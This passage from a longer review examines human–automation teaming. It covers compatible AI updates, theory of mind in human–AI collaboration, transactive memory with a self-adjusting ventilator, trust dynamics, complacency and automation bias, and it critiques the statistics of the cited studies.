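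The manufacturer then installs an update that is right for 18 of the 20 patients with asthma but only 72 of the 80 ordinary patients. The machine alone has improved and is now right for 90 patients. But the nurse still accepts its settings for the ordinary patients and sets the others herself. The team is now right for 90 patients, down from 98, because the new errors are among the patients for whom she had learned to trust the machine.

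Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the previous version. On three high-stakes classification tasks, standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors, meaning errors on cases that the old version got right:

training penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for new errors

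A larger λ makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user, since two nurses may have learned to rely on the same machine for different things. The results ranged from large gains for some users to losses for others, depending on how the researchers set the penalty. A manufacturer could instead tell the nurse what had changed, but that would help only if the manufacturer knew where the new errors were and could describe them in terms she could use at the bedside.

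With a language model, the operator mainly has to judge what it knows and what she needs to tell it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone got 55.5% right. After adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised their performance by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The people who did best alone did not always do best with an AI, and the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34.

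To find out what made someone good at working with an AI, the researchers had language models rate each person's messages for signs of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. Ratings were high when the person seemed to consider what the AI knew and adapted the message to it. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but there was no clear sign that they did better alone. The AI's replies were also slightly better on questions where a person's rating was higher than usual for them.

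This is some of the most direct evidence that understanding the machine helps the team, but it is not conclusive. The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from almost no effect to a large one. The ratings were also based on people's own messages, and a clear message may get a better reply whether or not its author thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the length and readability of the messages, among other things, but acknowledge that they did not establish cause and effect.

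### What the machine understands of the operator

A machine could try to infer how busy the operator is, what she wants or what she knows. Knowing how busy she is would help it choose when to interrupt. Joe and colleagues note that people time their interruptions according to how busy a colleague is, while automation often interrupts at a bad moment. Designers can reduce the problem without modelling the operator if they grade messages by importance. A ventilator that could also tell that the nurse was resuscitating someone could delay a reminder about its filter. But if it misjudged her workload or the urgency of the message, it might hold back something she needed to know. In 2004 Klein and colleagues reported that some researchers were already trying to infer people's mental state in real time from physiological measurements.

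Language models have made the most obvious progress in inferring what people want. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether an agent could infer the unspoken intention behind a person's instruction from the context they shared. The best versions, built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as the 52 people they were compared with, both in inferring the intention and in the quality of their actions and plans. The comparison somewhat favoured the machine, because those versions had a few worked examples that the people did not get. Even so, this is a large advance on the automation that Klein and colleagues described, which could hardly interpret its operators' signals.

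However, better inference has not reliably improved joint results. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four techniques that raise models' scores on theory-of-mind tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about what the characters believe. Two of the techniques change the model's instructions, for example by asking it to take the other person's perspective, and two train it further. The researchers applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B and had the models work with simulated users.

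On maths, physics and moral-reasoning questions, unmodified GPT-4o scored 83.2%, and its modified versions scored between 82.6% and 83.4%. Unmodified Llama scored 71.4%, and all its modified versions scored slightly lower. None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement on these questions, or on coding and document editing.

Results were better in conversations about emotional problems, where the two changes to the instructions raised GPT-4o's overall rating on one benchmark from 7.37 to 7.58. But when 100 real people held such conversations and ranked the different versions' replies, they showed no significant preference. Further training also lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

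Despite these results, it may still be useful for a machine to understand its user. The techniques may have taught the models to answer questions about stories without helping them much with a live partner, and a simulated user may not have the hidden confusions of a real one. Still, Gong and colleagues found that attempts to make the AI better at understanding people made no measurable difference, whereas Riedl and Weidmann, using the same collection of questions, found that people who took more account of the AI got more out of it.

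Other evidence is mixed. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) describes a study in which an AI's theory-of-mind ability had no significant effect on its team's performance. It argues that researchers should stop asking whether an AI can pass theory-of-mind tests and instead study how it changes the behaviour of the people who work with it. *DPMT* (2025) reports that people playing a shared computer game collaborated better with an agent that models its partner's thinking than with a version that lacked this ability. But the people in that experiment followed fixed strategies, which presumably made them much easier to model than a nurse who changes her plan when the patient's condition changes.

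Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people adapt to current models but that the models do not yet adapt to people. They infer this indirectly, from a statistical pattern. Some people were consistently better with an AI, but the researchers found no sign of the extra interactions they would expect if both sides were adapting. Both their study and Gong and colleagues' used models from 2024, and newer ones may adapt better.

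Machines that adapt to their operators may become harder for them to understand. Klein and colleagues warned in 2004 that a more adaptable machine may also be less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adapt to a machine that keeps adapting to them. Suppose a ventilator learns that the night nurse prefers early alarms and the day nurse prefers few. Each may be better off on her own shift. But a nurse covering for a colleague could wait for an alarm that the ventilator has learned to delay, unless it shows her whose preferences it is following.

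### How misunderstandings come to light

People can repair a misunderstanding only if somebody notices it. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, a 2025 experiment at Beijing University of Chemical Technology, compared misunderstandings involving omissions with those involving ambiguous messages. An omission leaves out something important, as when a partner responds to only half of a plan. An ambiguous message can mean several things, such as "You should know what I mean." The 126 participants, aged 18 to 25, planned columns for a popular-science account on astronomy and wrote a 500-word article with a partner. The partner was either an AI whose replies the researchers had largely scripted or a trained assistant posing as another participant.

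Ambiguity did more harm than omission, both to how well people thought they had communicated and to the quality of their work. This is probably because a missing answer is easy to notice and ask about, while two people can go on for some time without realising they have understood a vague sentence differently. The difference in communication ratings was greater with an AI partner, and trust showed a very small effect of the same kind. The corresponding effect on performance was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The paper's abstract attributes the loss of trust to omissions by the AI, but its detailed results point to ambiguity.

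Another weakness of the results on trust is that every participant encountered both kinds of misunderstanding but rated their partner's trustworthiness only once, at the end. It is hard to see how a single rating could separate the effects of the two.

Conversation gives people a chance to find out that something has gone wrong. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people who could talk with the AI did better than they had alone, even on questions the AI could not solve on its own. The researchers applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people did other tasks, some with an AI that gave advice and an explanation but could not answer their questions. In that experiment, people with the AI did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks and participants also differed, so the lack of conversation may not fully explain the difference. Conversation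 did not prevent every misunderstanding, either. People working with GPT-4o sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in most of those cases the AI's advice had been correct.

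## Why transactive memory models fit these teams poorly

People who work together do not all need to know the same things. A nurse who can't remember whether two drugs interact only has to remember that the pharmacist will know. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner called this arrangement transactive memory, in which people use one another as memory aids and each keeps track of who knows what. Unlike a shared mental model, transactive memory is useful because people know different things.

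Researchers first studied transactive memory in couples and then in work groups, and some now apply it to teams that include a machine. But the theory assumes that team members keep track of one another, which most automation doesn't do.

### How a group remembers

*Cognition and the Web* (Heersmink and Sutton, 2018) draws on Wegner's papers to describe three processes that he considered necessary for a transactive memory system. In directory updating, members learn what the others are likely to know. They may agree on who will remember what, notice that somebody is better at a subject, or recall that a colleague has seen information they have not. In information allocation, they pass new information to whoever is best placed to keep it. In retrieval coordination, they use the directory to work out whom to ask, and in what order. Wegner also thought such a system could form only because "individuals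 in a group accept responsibility for knowledge".

Huebner's *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* describes an experiment that Wegner and two colleagues published in 1991. Romantic couples and pairs of strangers tried to remember a list of items from several categories. The researchers told half of the pairs which categories each person should concentrate on and gave the others no instructions. Couples without instructions remembered the most items, 31.4 on average. Strangers remembered 30.1 with instructions and 27.6 without. Couples with instructions remembered the fewest, 23.8.

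Wegner's explanation was that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, and the instructions conflicted with it. If he was right, a hospital that gives an experienced ward a machine with a fixed job may disturb an arrangement that the staff have never written down. Huebner also cites later research on small work groups, which found that on some tasks, groups that trained together did little better than groups whose members only learned each other's roles. This is more encouraging for machines, because a good training day could teach the nurse what a ventilator does, though it would not give the ventilator any information about the nurse's role.

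Researchers can't see the directory in people's heads, so they look for signs of it. Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, uses a 15-item questionnaire by Kyle Lewis that covers three signs: specialisation (members know different things), credibility (they believe what the others know is reliable) and coordination (they work together smoothly).

### One team with and without a machine

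Suppose a nurse, a respiratory therapist and a pharmacist are looking after a patient with severe asthma who is on a simple ventilator. Thirty facts matter to his treatment that night, ten about his general condition, ten about his breathing and ten about his drugs. If each person learns the ten facts on a different subject and remembers whom to ask about the other two, each has twelve things to remember and can find out all thirty facts.

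The patient's daughter tells the nurse that his lungs emptied very slowly during his last attack, and that one sedative wore off sooner than the doctors expected. The nurse allocates this information by telling the therapist about the lungs and the pharmacist about the sedative. The therapist mentions that he used to work in an asthma clinic, so the nurse updates her directory of who knows what and will ask him about more than ventilator settings. At three in the morning, the pressure in the patient's airways rises. The nurse asks the therapist, who gives the patient longer to breathe out but suspects that the patient is also waking up and straining against the ventilator. He sends her to the pharmacist, who knows when the patient had his last dose. They coordinate retrieval successfully because the therapist knows the limits of his own knowledge and who can help beyond them.

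The nurse, the pharmacist and the therapist need six directory entries between them, because each has to know what the other two know. If a self-adjusting ventilator replaces the therapist and the simple ventilator, only four entries are left. The nurse and the pharmacist still have entries for each other, and both can learn what the ventilator does, but it has no entry for either of them. The nurse's entry for the ventilator may also be wrong, because she may treat it as the authority on everything to do with breathing when it covers only what its sensors measure. If she had overestimated the therapist's knowledge in the same way, he would have corrected her by saying that he knew nothing about the earlier attack.

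Allocation fails both to and from the ventilator. When the daughter mentions the slow lungs, the nurse can enter the remark as a setting, if the ventilator has a suitable one, or remember it herself. If four of the ten facts about breathing are history of this kind, she has to remember fourteen facts instead of ten, or the team has access to only twenty-six. The ventilator may have measured the patient's growing effort for an hour, and may even display it, but it doesn't alert the pharmacist because its program doesn't connect effort with sedation.

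When the pressure rises, the nurse can read it and see the ventilator's latest adjustments. The ventilator keeps adjusting, within its limits, for a problem caused by the drugs. Unless a designer foresaw this case, the ventilator gives no sign that the problem is beyond what it can handle, and it can't direct her to anyone else.

An update like those Bansal and colleagues studied may then make the nurse's directory entry outdated. Huebner compares losing a partner to getting the error message for a web page that no longer exists, because the survivor still has a directory entry that leads nowhere. An altered machine can be more dangerous than a missing one because it still gives an answer.

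Designers could fix some of these failures, for instance by adding a field for the patient's history or an alarm that goes to the pharmacist. These examples show only that this kind of ventilator has the failures. Whether all machines share them is a separate question, which philosophers have debated in the case of the Web.

### The dispute over the Web

Wegner himself came to think that machines could belong to a transactive memory system. In experiments he published with Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu in 2011, hard questions made people think of computers, and people put less effort into remembering statements they expected to be able to look up. They often remembered where to find a statement but could not recall it exactly. The researchers concluded that people rely on the Internet through the same processes they use to rely on one another. In 2012 Wegner wrote in the *New York Times* that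 people connected to their machines could all belong to "the biggest, smartest mind ever".

Heersmink and Sutton point out that nobody in these experiments used the Web, since the statements were stored in folders on a laboratory computer. They also compare the Web with Wegner's three processes. People build a directory of what is likely to be online, mostly through thousands of hours of browsing, but they cannot negotiate with the Web about who will remember what. Users allocate information to it only in personal applications such as an online calendar, and nearly everything else they look up was already there. Retrieval mostly runs one way, from the Web to the user. Each process occurs somewhere on the Web, but Heersmink and Sutton argue that the three never occur together on one page. They call most of the Web a scaffold for memory, because users depend on it for what they remember and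 it does not depend on them.

They illustrate what is missing with a long-married couple who were trying to name a show they had seen on their honeymoon more than forty years earlier. The wife couldn't remember the title, but she mentioned that John Hanson was in it, which prompted her husband to recall *Desert Song*. Google's autocomplete also offers cues, but it draws them from search histories and the user's location rather than from a shared experience like the couple's evening at the show.

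Huebner comes to a similar conclusion from a theory of how memory works. He argues that people store sketches of events and fill them in when they remember. Two people can fill in the sketches together by prompting each other, and part of the remembering then takes place between them. A web search only supplies material for a process inside one person's head. John Dean, who testified about President Nixon's part in Watergate, used newspaper clippings to jog his memory, but the newspapers did not become part of his memory. Huebner allows that a phone could take part in remembering if it had its own sketchy records of events involving it and its owner, and if the two prompted each other until they had produced a common account.

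Many human teams would fail Huebner's test as well. He excludes people who use each other only as sources of information, which is mostly how the nurse, the therapist and the pharmacist used each other that night. His argument therefore doesn't show that a ward would lose anything by replacing the therapist. Heersmink and Sutton's comparison is more useful to a designer because it identifies the missing processes. But they wrote about web pages and search engines, and people can now exchange prompts with a language model for as long as they like. That gives them some of the back-and-forth that the couple had, but not a shared experience like the couple's honeymoon.

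### The case for including machines

In *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2024) argue that some machines already take part in transactive memory. They studied two health-coaching programs that run on the same software. MAX taught patients aged 10 to 15 to manage their asthma, and PEACH provided ten weeks of coaching to people who wanted to change a personality trait. They analysed interviews with developers, doctors and asthma experts, as well as user feedback and documents about the programs.

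MAX did some of what the ventilator in the example could not. It stored which relative was supporting each child and texted that person when it was time to help. It could also prompt the relative to film the child inhaling, so a health professional could assess the child's technique. In one study, 99.5% of the 15,152 conversational turns were between patients and MAX, and only 74 were between patients and professionals.

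According to Hopf and colleagues, people include a machine in their team's transactive memory when it does a task at least as well as a person would, and otherwise use it as a store of information. For instance, patients treated the coach only as a store when it offered a few fixed replies. Hopf and colleagues also argue that a machine has something like a person's individual memory, because its learning algorithms extract patterns that people can use but hardly interpret.

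This is better evidence that a machine can be a useful source than that it can keep track of its partners. MAX worked with the roles its designers had planned (patient, relative and professional), and Hopf and colleagues don't show that it learned who was good at what. They leave open whether a machine can have a meta-memory, their term for the directory, and assigned 120 passages to transactive memory but only two to meta-memory. Without a directory it can revise, a machine can carry out an allocation somebody else has planned, but it can't work out who needs a new piece of information. The study also relied heavily on people who had developed the programs, and did not compare these teams with similar teams that had no coach.

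More recent work consists of proposals. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, uses transactive memory theory to look for ways to improve how people and AI agents interact, but grants that it is not evident such teams could develop this kind of memory. McWilliams and Randolph (2026), in *Trust in AI-Augmented Virtual Teams*, plan to test whether transactive memory affects trust between colleagues and trust in a particular AI assistant, and whether these in turn affect how teams share and apply knowledge. Their model includes people's trust in the assistant but not the assistant's estimate of the people.

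### Intensive-care teams with a self-adjusting ventilator

Most experiments on AI teammates use a person who pretends to be the AI. *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) instead studied 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with a real self-adjusting ventilator during their yearly simulation training at a Swiss teaching hospital. All participants had at least six months' experience with the ventilator. The researchers randomly assigned them to 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a heart attack, septic shock or multiple injuries including a collapsed lung, while the ventilator handled its breathing.

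A trained observer coded 9,850 events in the recordings, such as getting information from the ventilator or a colleague, proposing a new hypothesis, or speaking up with information that contradicted what the team was saying or doing. Two senior doctors scored the treatment against checklists of 29 to 34 items, and the researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they did any of these things, including getting information from the ventilator.

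The difference was in which behaviour came next. In the table, a positive z means that one behaviour directly followed another more often than expected by chance, and a negative z means less often. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant. The last column gives the two-sided p value for each z.

| What people did, and what came next | Teams | z | Printed p | p from z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
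| Consulted the ventilator, then a new hypothesis | Higher | 3.01 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| | Lower | 1.55 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Consulted a colleague, then a new hypothesis | Higher | −2.68 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| | Lower | −3.03 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then speaking up | Higher | 5.09 | 0.000 | below 0.001 |
| | Lower | 0.87 | 0.273 | 0.38 |
| Consulted a colleague, then speaking up | Higher | −2.06 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
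| | Lower | −1.92 | 0.063 | 0.055 |

In higher-performing teams, new hypotheses and objections were more common than expected right after someone consulted the ventilator. In both groups, they were less common than expected after someone consulted a colleague, although the last figure in the table falls just short of significance. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that the ventilator may hold information that nobody else has, whereas people in groups tend to go over what everyone already knows. They also suggest that people find it easier to object based on a machine's reading than on a colleague's opinion. They worry that staff could start to hide behind the technology and stop voicing their own doubts.

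Several of the printed p values do not match their z values. The most important error is p = 0.012 for z = 1.55, which makes a non-significant result look significant and is probably a misplaced decimal point. Five of the others equal the height of the normal curve at that z instead of the area in its tails, so somebody may have used the wrong spreadsheet function. If the z values are right, they still support most of the pattern.

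The claim that better teams responded differently to the ventilator needs a further test, because a result can be significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. A rough test divides the difference between the two z values by the square root of 2. For speaking up, this gives (5.09 − 0.87) / √2, or 2.98, which is significant. For new hypotheses, it gives (3.01 − 1.55) / √2, or 1.03, which is not. Even this test overstates the evidence, because it ignores that the events came from only 22 or 23 teams in each group, and a few talkative teams could account for much of the pattern.

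The study was observational, so good teams may have made better use of the ventilator because they were already good. Splitting the teams at the median also puts two teams with nearly equal scores into opposite groups. The apparent harm of consulting a colleague may be partly an artifact of counting only the very next event. A question to a colleague usually leads to an answer and then another question, so the researchers would have missed a hypothesis that came three remarks later.

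The study's main limitation for transactive memory is that it covers only people drawing information from the machine. Bienefeld and colleagues write that such a machine cannot offer its assessment of the situation unprompted, so a person has to report it. The staff therefore did the ventilator's share of the allocation as well as their own.

### An AI newcomer

Larson studied what happens when an AI joins people who have already begun to learn who knows what. In 63 small teams, 149 people met by video to rank items for survival and think of creative uses for objects. The teams did one round without an AI, watched a five-minute video about an AI called Vero, and then did two rounds with it. Vero was secretly a research assistant who followed a script and appeared as an animation. Only 4.7% of the participants thought Vero was most likely a person posing as an AI.

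After watching the video of Vero, but before working with it, participants answered Lewis's questions again with Vero in mind. They scored specialisation at 3.34 out of 5, about the same as the 3.29 they had given their human team. Credibility fell from 4.15 to 3.61 and coordination from 4.24 to 3.39. So they expected Vero to bring its own knowledge, but had less confidence in that knowledge and in how well everyone would work together. Part of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity, since they had just worked with the people for twenty minutes and had only seen Vero in a video.

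People's expectations of the technology predicted how they fitted Vero into the team's memory, but how well the team's own transactive memory had developed did not. This suggests that a team that is good at knowing which member knows what has no head start when a machine joins, although the teams studied had very little time to develop such a memory.

Larson also asked participants what they thought Vero made of their expertise. This is a sensible addition to the theory, but the answers can't show whether Vero actually had a directory, only what people believed about it. Adding all the new questions about Vero raised the explained variation in how much teams talked in the last round from 15% to 34%. The new questions did not significantly improve predictions of performance, cohesion or team viability.

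Some Veros supplied facts and ideas, some only managed the discussion, and some did both. All three kinds began with ratings of about 3.7 for their expected performance, expertise and ability to act independently. By the end, ratings had fallen to 2.85 for the Veros that only managed the discussion and risen to about 3.9 for the others. Teams with a Vero that only managed the discussion also did worse on the survival task, which is unsurprising because the other Veros supplied relevant facts.

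Vero came closest to coordinating retrieval when it managed the discussion. But it urged everybody to share ideas, whereas a colleague with a good directory of who knows what would have asked the one person likely to know. People might value a machine that could do that, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Agents that remember the people they work with

Some AI agents now keep notes from one conversation to the next and build a profile of the user. An agent of this kind on the ward's messaging system could take part in all three of Wegner's processes. It could record that the pharmacist deals with sedation and the therapist with asthma, send each of them the relevant part of what the daughter said, and tell the nurse at three in the morning whom to call.

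A directory has to compare what several people know, though, while a user profile may cover only one person's preferences and circumstances. If the nurse, the therapist and the pharmacist each have an assistant with its own notes, the ward has three profiles but no common record of who knows what. An agent that serves all three needs rules about what it may repeat. Colleagues usually rely on tact for this, but a hospital would have to decide in advance whether the agent may pass on to the nurse's manager what she says about her own workload.

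The agent would also have to infer expertise correctly. Someone who asks many questions about sedation may be a beginner or a specialist checking a detail. The agent would need an accurate record of its own knowledge too, so that it referred the nurse to a colleague when a question went beyond that knowledge. Lasting memory of the nurse does not provide this record, so the agent can still give her a confident wrong answer.

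Bienefeld and colleagues note that developers currently freeze the algorithms of AI systems certified as medical devices once the systems are in clinical use. Freezing them avoids the unpredictability that Klein and colleagues feared in adaptable machines, but it also stops the machine from learning anything about the nurse. Developers could instead freeze the part of the machine that ventilates the patient and let only its notes about the staff change.

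Little evidence yet shows that lasting memory helps a team in this way. The closest evidence is the case study by Hopf and colleagues, whose programs stored relatives' roles and unfinished tasks but did not track anyone's expertise. A direct test would give some teams an agent that keeps a record of who knows what, and give others the same agent with its memory wiped between sessions. Each important fact would be known to only one person. If the agent's memory works as a directory, teams whose agent keeps its memory should find those facts faster. They should also do worse for a while if the researchers swap two members' specialities without telling the agent.

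## When operators trust automation too much or too little

A nurse who works with a self-adjusting ventilator may expect too much or too little of it. Researchers have studied both mistakes for more than thirty years. They usually infer how much people trust a machine from their behavior, such as missing a fault or rejecting good advice. That inference is often weak, because trust is only one influence on behavior.

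### Trust and self-confidence

Automation is only worth using if it is better than the alternative, which for the nurse is often setting the ventilator by hand. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment on a similar choice in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. A pump developed a fault on two of the later trials. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

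Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also asked people how confident they were in controlling the plant by hand. Trust and self-confidence together predicted when people used the automatic controllers. A statistical model that combined them with each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. Some of the model's fit came from these leanings, which corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results.

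The rule from this research, as summarised in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), is that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take manual control when they trust themselves more.

Suppose an experienced nurse rates her trust in a ventilator's automatic mode at 7 out of 10 and in her own skill at 9, while a nurse in his first month rates his at 5 and 3. By Lee and Moray's rule, she will set the ventilator by hand and he will leave it on automatic, so the nurse who trusts the machine less relies on it more. If he relies on it when he shouldn't, lowering his trust in it may not help much, because he has no better alternative. This is one reason trust guides reliance without determining it, as Lee and See emphasise.

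### How trust changes after successes and failures

Yang and colleagues measured trust after every piece of advice. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, then distracted them for four minutes by having them write down what they knew about famous people. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of them, and participants chose again. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

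| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust two to four times as much as right advice raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same difference with only one or two failures, and it persisted here even when the aid failed 12 times in 40.

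Someone who simply kept count of an aid's successes and failures would react more strongly to the rarer failures, so people who do this may not be overreacting. If a ventilator has chosen well 8 times out of 10, a nurse keeping count would estimate its reliability at 80%. Another success would raise her estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82%, while a failure would lower it to 8 out of 11, or 73%. The failure moves her estimate four times as far because failures have been rarer. However, if people were simply counting, the size of these changes would also depend on the aid's reliability, and Yang and colleagues found no significant evidence that it did.

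Yang and colleagues found better evidence of bias in how people reacted to the same wrong advice. Trust in the aid fell 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer to follow the advice, but only 3.7 points when they ignored it and were right. The researchers call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. However, they could not assign people to follow or ignore the advice, and those who followed it may have trusted the aid more to begin with and so had more trust to lose. If the effect is real, a nurse who catches a dangerous ventilator setting in time will lose less trust in the machine than one whose patient comes to harm, even though the ventilator made the same mistake. Staff on a ward with many near misses could then trust their ventilators too much.

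Correct advice also raised trust less when people had already found the answer themselves. Experts may therefore take longer than novices to trust a good machine, in addition to having more confidence in their own skill. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat trust and self-confidence as independent.

By the last trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. The small changes had added up, so that the groups with more reliable aids trusted them more on average. These numbers don't show that anyone's trust was well calibrated, because a trust rating of 80 doesn't mean that a person expects the aid to be right 80% of the time.

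Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, did not replicate Muir and Moray's finding that faith in automation matters early. They repeated the original procedure with students in a simulated pasteurising plant, and faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The original experiment is therefore not enough to support the idea that people start with faith in a machine and only later look at its record.

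### Complacency

An operator who trusts a machine too much should be slow to notice when it fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

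After about twenty minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

Researchers call this poor monitoring automation-induced complacency. The second experiment suggests that the cause is competition for attention, rather than the smugness or laziness that "complacency" implies, because people found the same kind of system easy to watch when they had nothing else to do. Going from the first experiment to the second is like a nurse going from four patients to one.

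Excessive trust does not obviously explain the first experiment either, because the constant-reliability condition included automation that was constantly poor. People may look less often at something that never changes. In related work by the same three researchers, people who scored higher on a complacency questionnaire caught more failures, which also casts doubt on a simple link between trusting attitudes and poor monitoring.

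### Automation bias

Complacency means watching an automated process too little, as when a nurse doesn't look at a ventilator's readings for hours because the machine has always worked. Automation bias means using a machine's advice or alerts in place of one's own search for information, as when the ventilator recommends a higher pressure and the nurse agrees without noticing that the pressure gauge is already in the red. The two overlap when a machine fails to report a problem and the operator doesn't notice it either.

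The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking other information, or even when that information contradicts the instruction.

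*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on these errors. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a moving target aligned with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when any of several gauges went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

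Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The starred figure is not in the report but was calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
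| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6* |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they did better over all 100 events, because the aid helped them with events that the other students often missed. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without automation did better, but according to the NASA report, this was true only of events where the aid went wrong.

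Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as alarming for modern cockpits. Whether they are depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The aid prevented about eleven mistakes by its users and caused about six. If the mistakes it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented, the students would have been better off without it. That might well be true of mistakes in a cockpit, but an experiment with students and coloured gauges can't establish it.

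The students underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81% on average when the true figure was 94%. They similarly underestimated how often its instructions were right. By their own account they trusted the aid too little, yet they still relied on it when they should not have.

Differences between students suggest that attitudes mattered. Those who believed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy, or that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map, made more errors of both kinds (correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. The report's text reverses this relationship at one point, but its table is clear. Because the students answered these questions at the end, those who had relied heavily on the aid may also have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had done.

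Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for watching the instruments. Crews again made both kinds of error, missing an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and following 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, though the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Still, a hospital can't assume that two nurses will catch a mistake just because both are supposed to be looking.

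Professionals make these errors too. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the wrong advice. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Experience may help people recognise a bad recommendation, but it also gives them many more hours of watching the machine work without trouble, which may make them less likely to look for a problem it has not reported.

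### Whether a missed failure shows over-trust

An operator can miss a failure even if she trusts the machine exactly as much as its reliability warrants. Checking takes time, and a nurse who watched a reliable ventilator all night would neglect her other patients. The best amount of checking depends on how often the machine fails, how much harm an unnoticed failure does and what else the operator could be doing.

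Suppose the ventilator sometimes develops a minor fault in the way it moistens the air. Each check costs the nurse c minutes, the fault occurs f times an hour on average, and every hour that it goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing h minutes of her time. If she checks every t hours, a fault will last for half that interval on average before she finds it. As long as faults are rare, her costs are roughly:

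cost per hour = c / t + f × h × t / 2

The first part falls as she checks less often, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when:

t = √(2c / (f × h))

If a check takes an operator one minute, a fault occurs once in 100 hours, and each hour it goes unnoticed is as bad as 200 minutes spent checking, she should check every hour. If the fault occurs only once in 10,000 hours, she should check every ten hours, and when it happens it will go unnoticed for five hours on average. An investigator who looked only at that incident would probably call her complacent, although she had followed the best possible policy.

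This argument doesn't excuse every missed failure. If the nurse went ten hours without checking for a fault that could kill a patient, she would be negligent, because h would be enormous. The best strategy also depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. There, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have. But their monitoring grew more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

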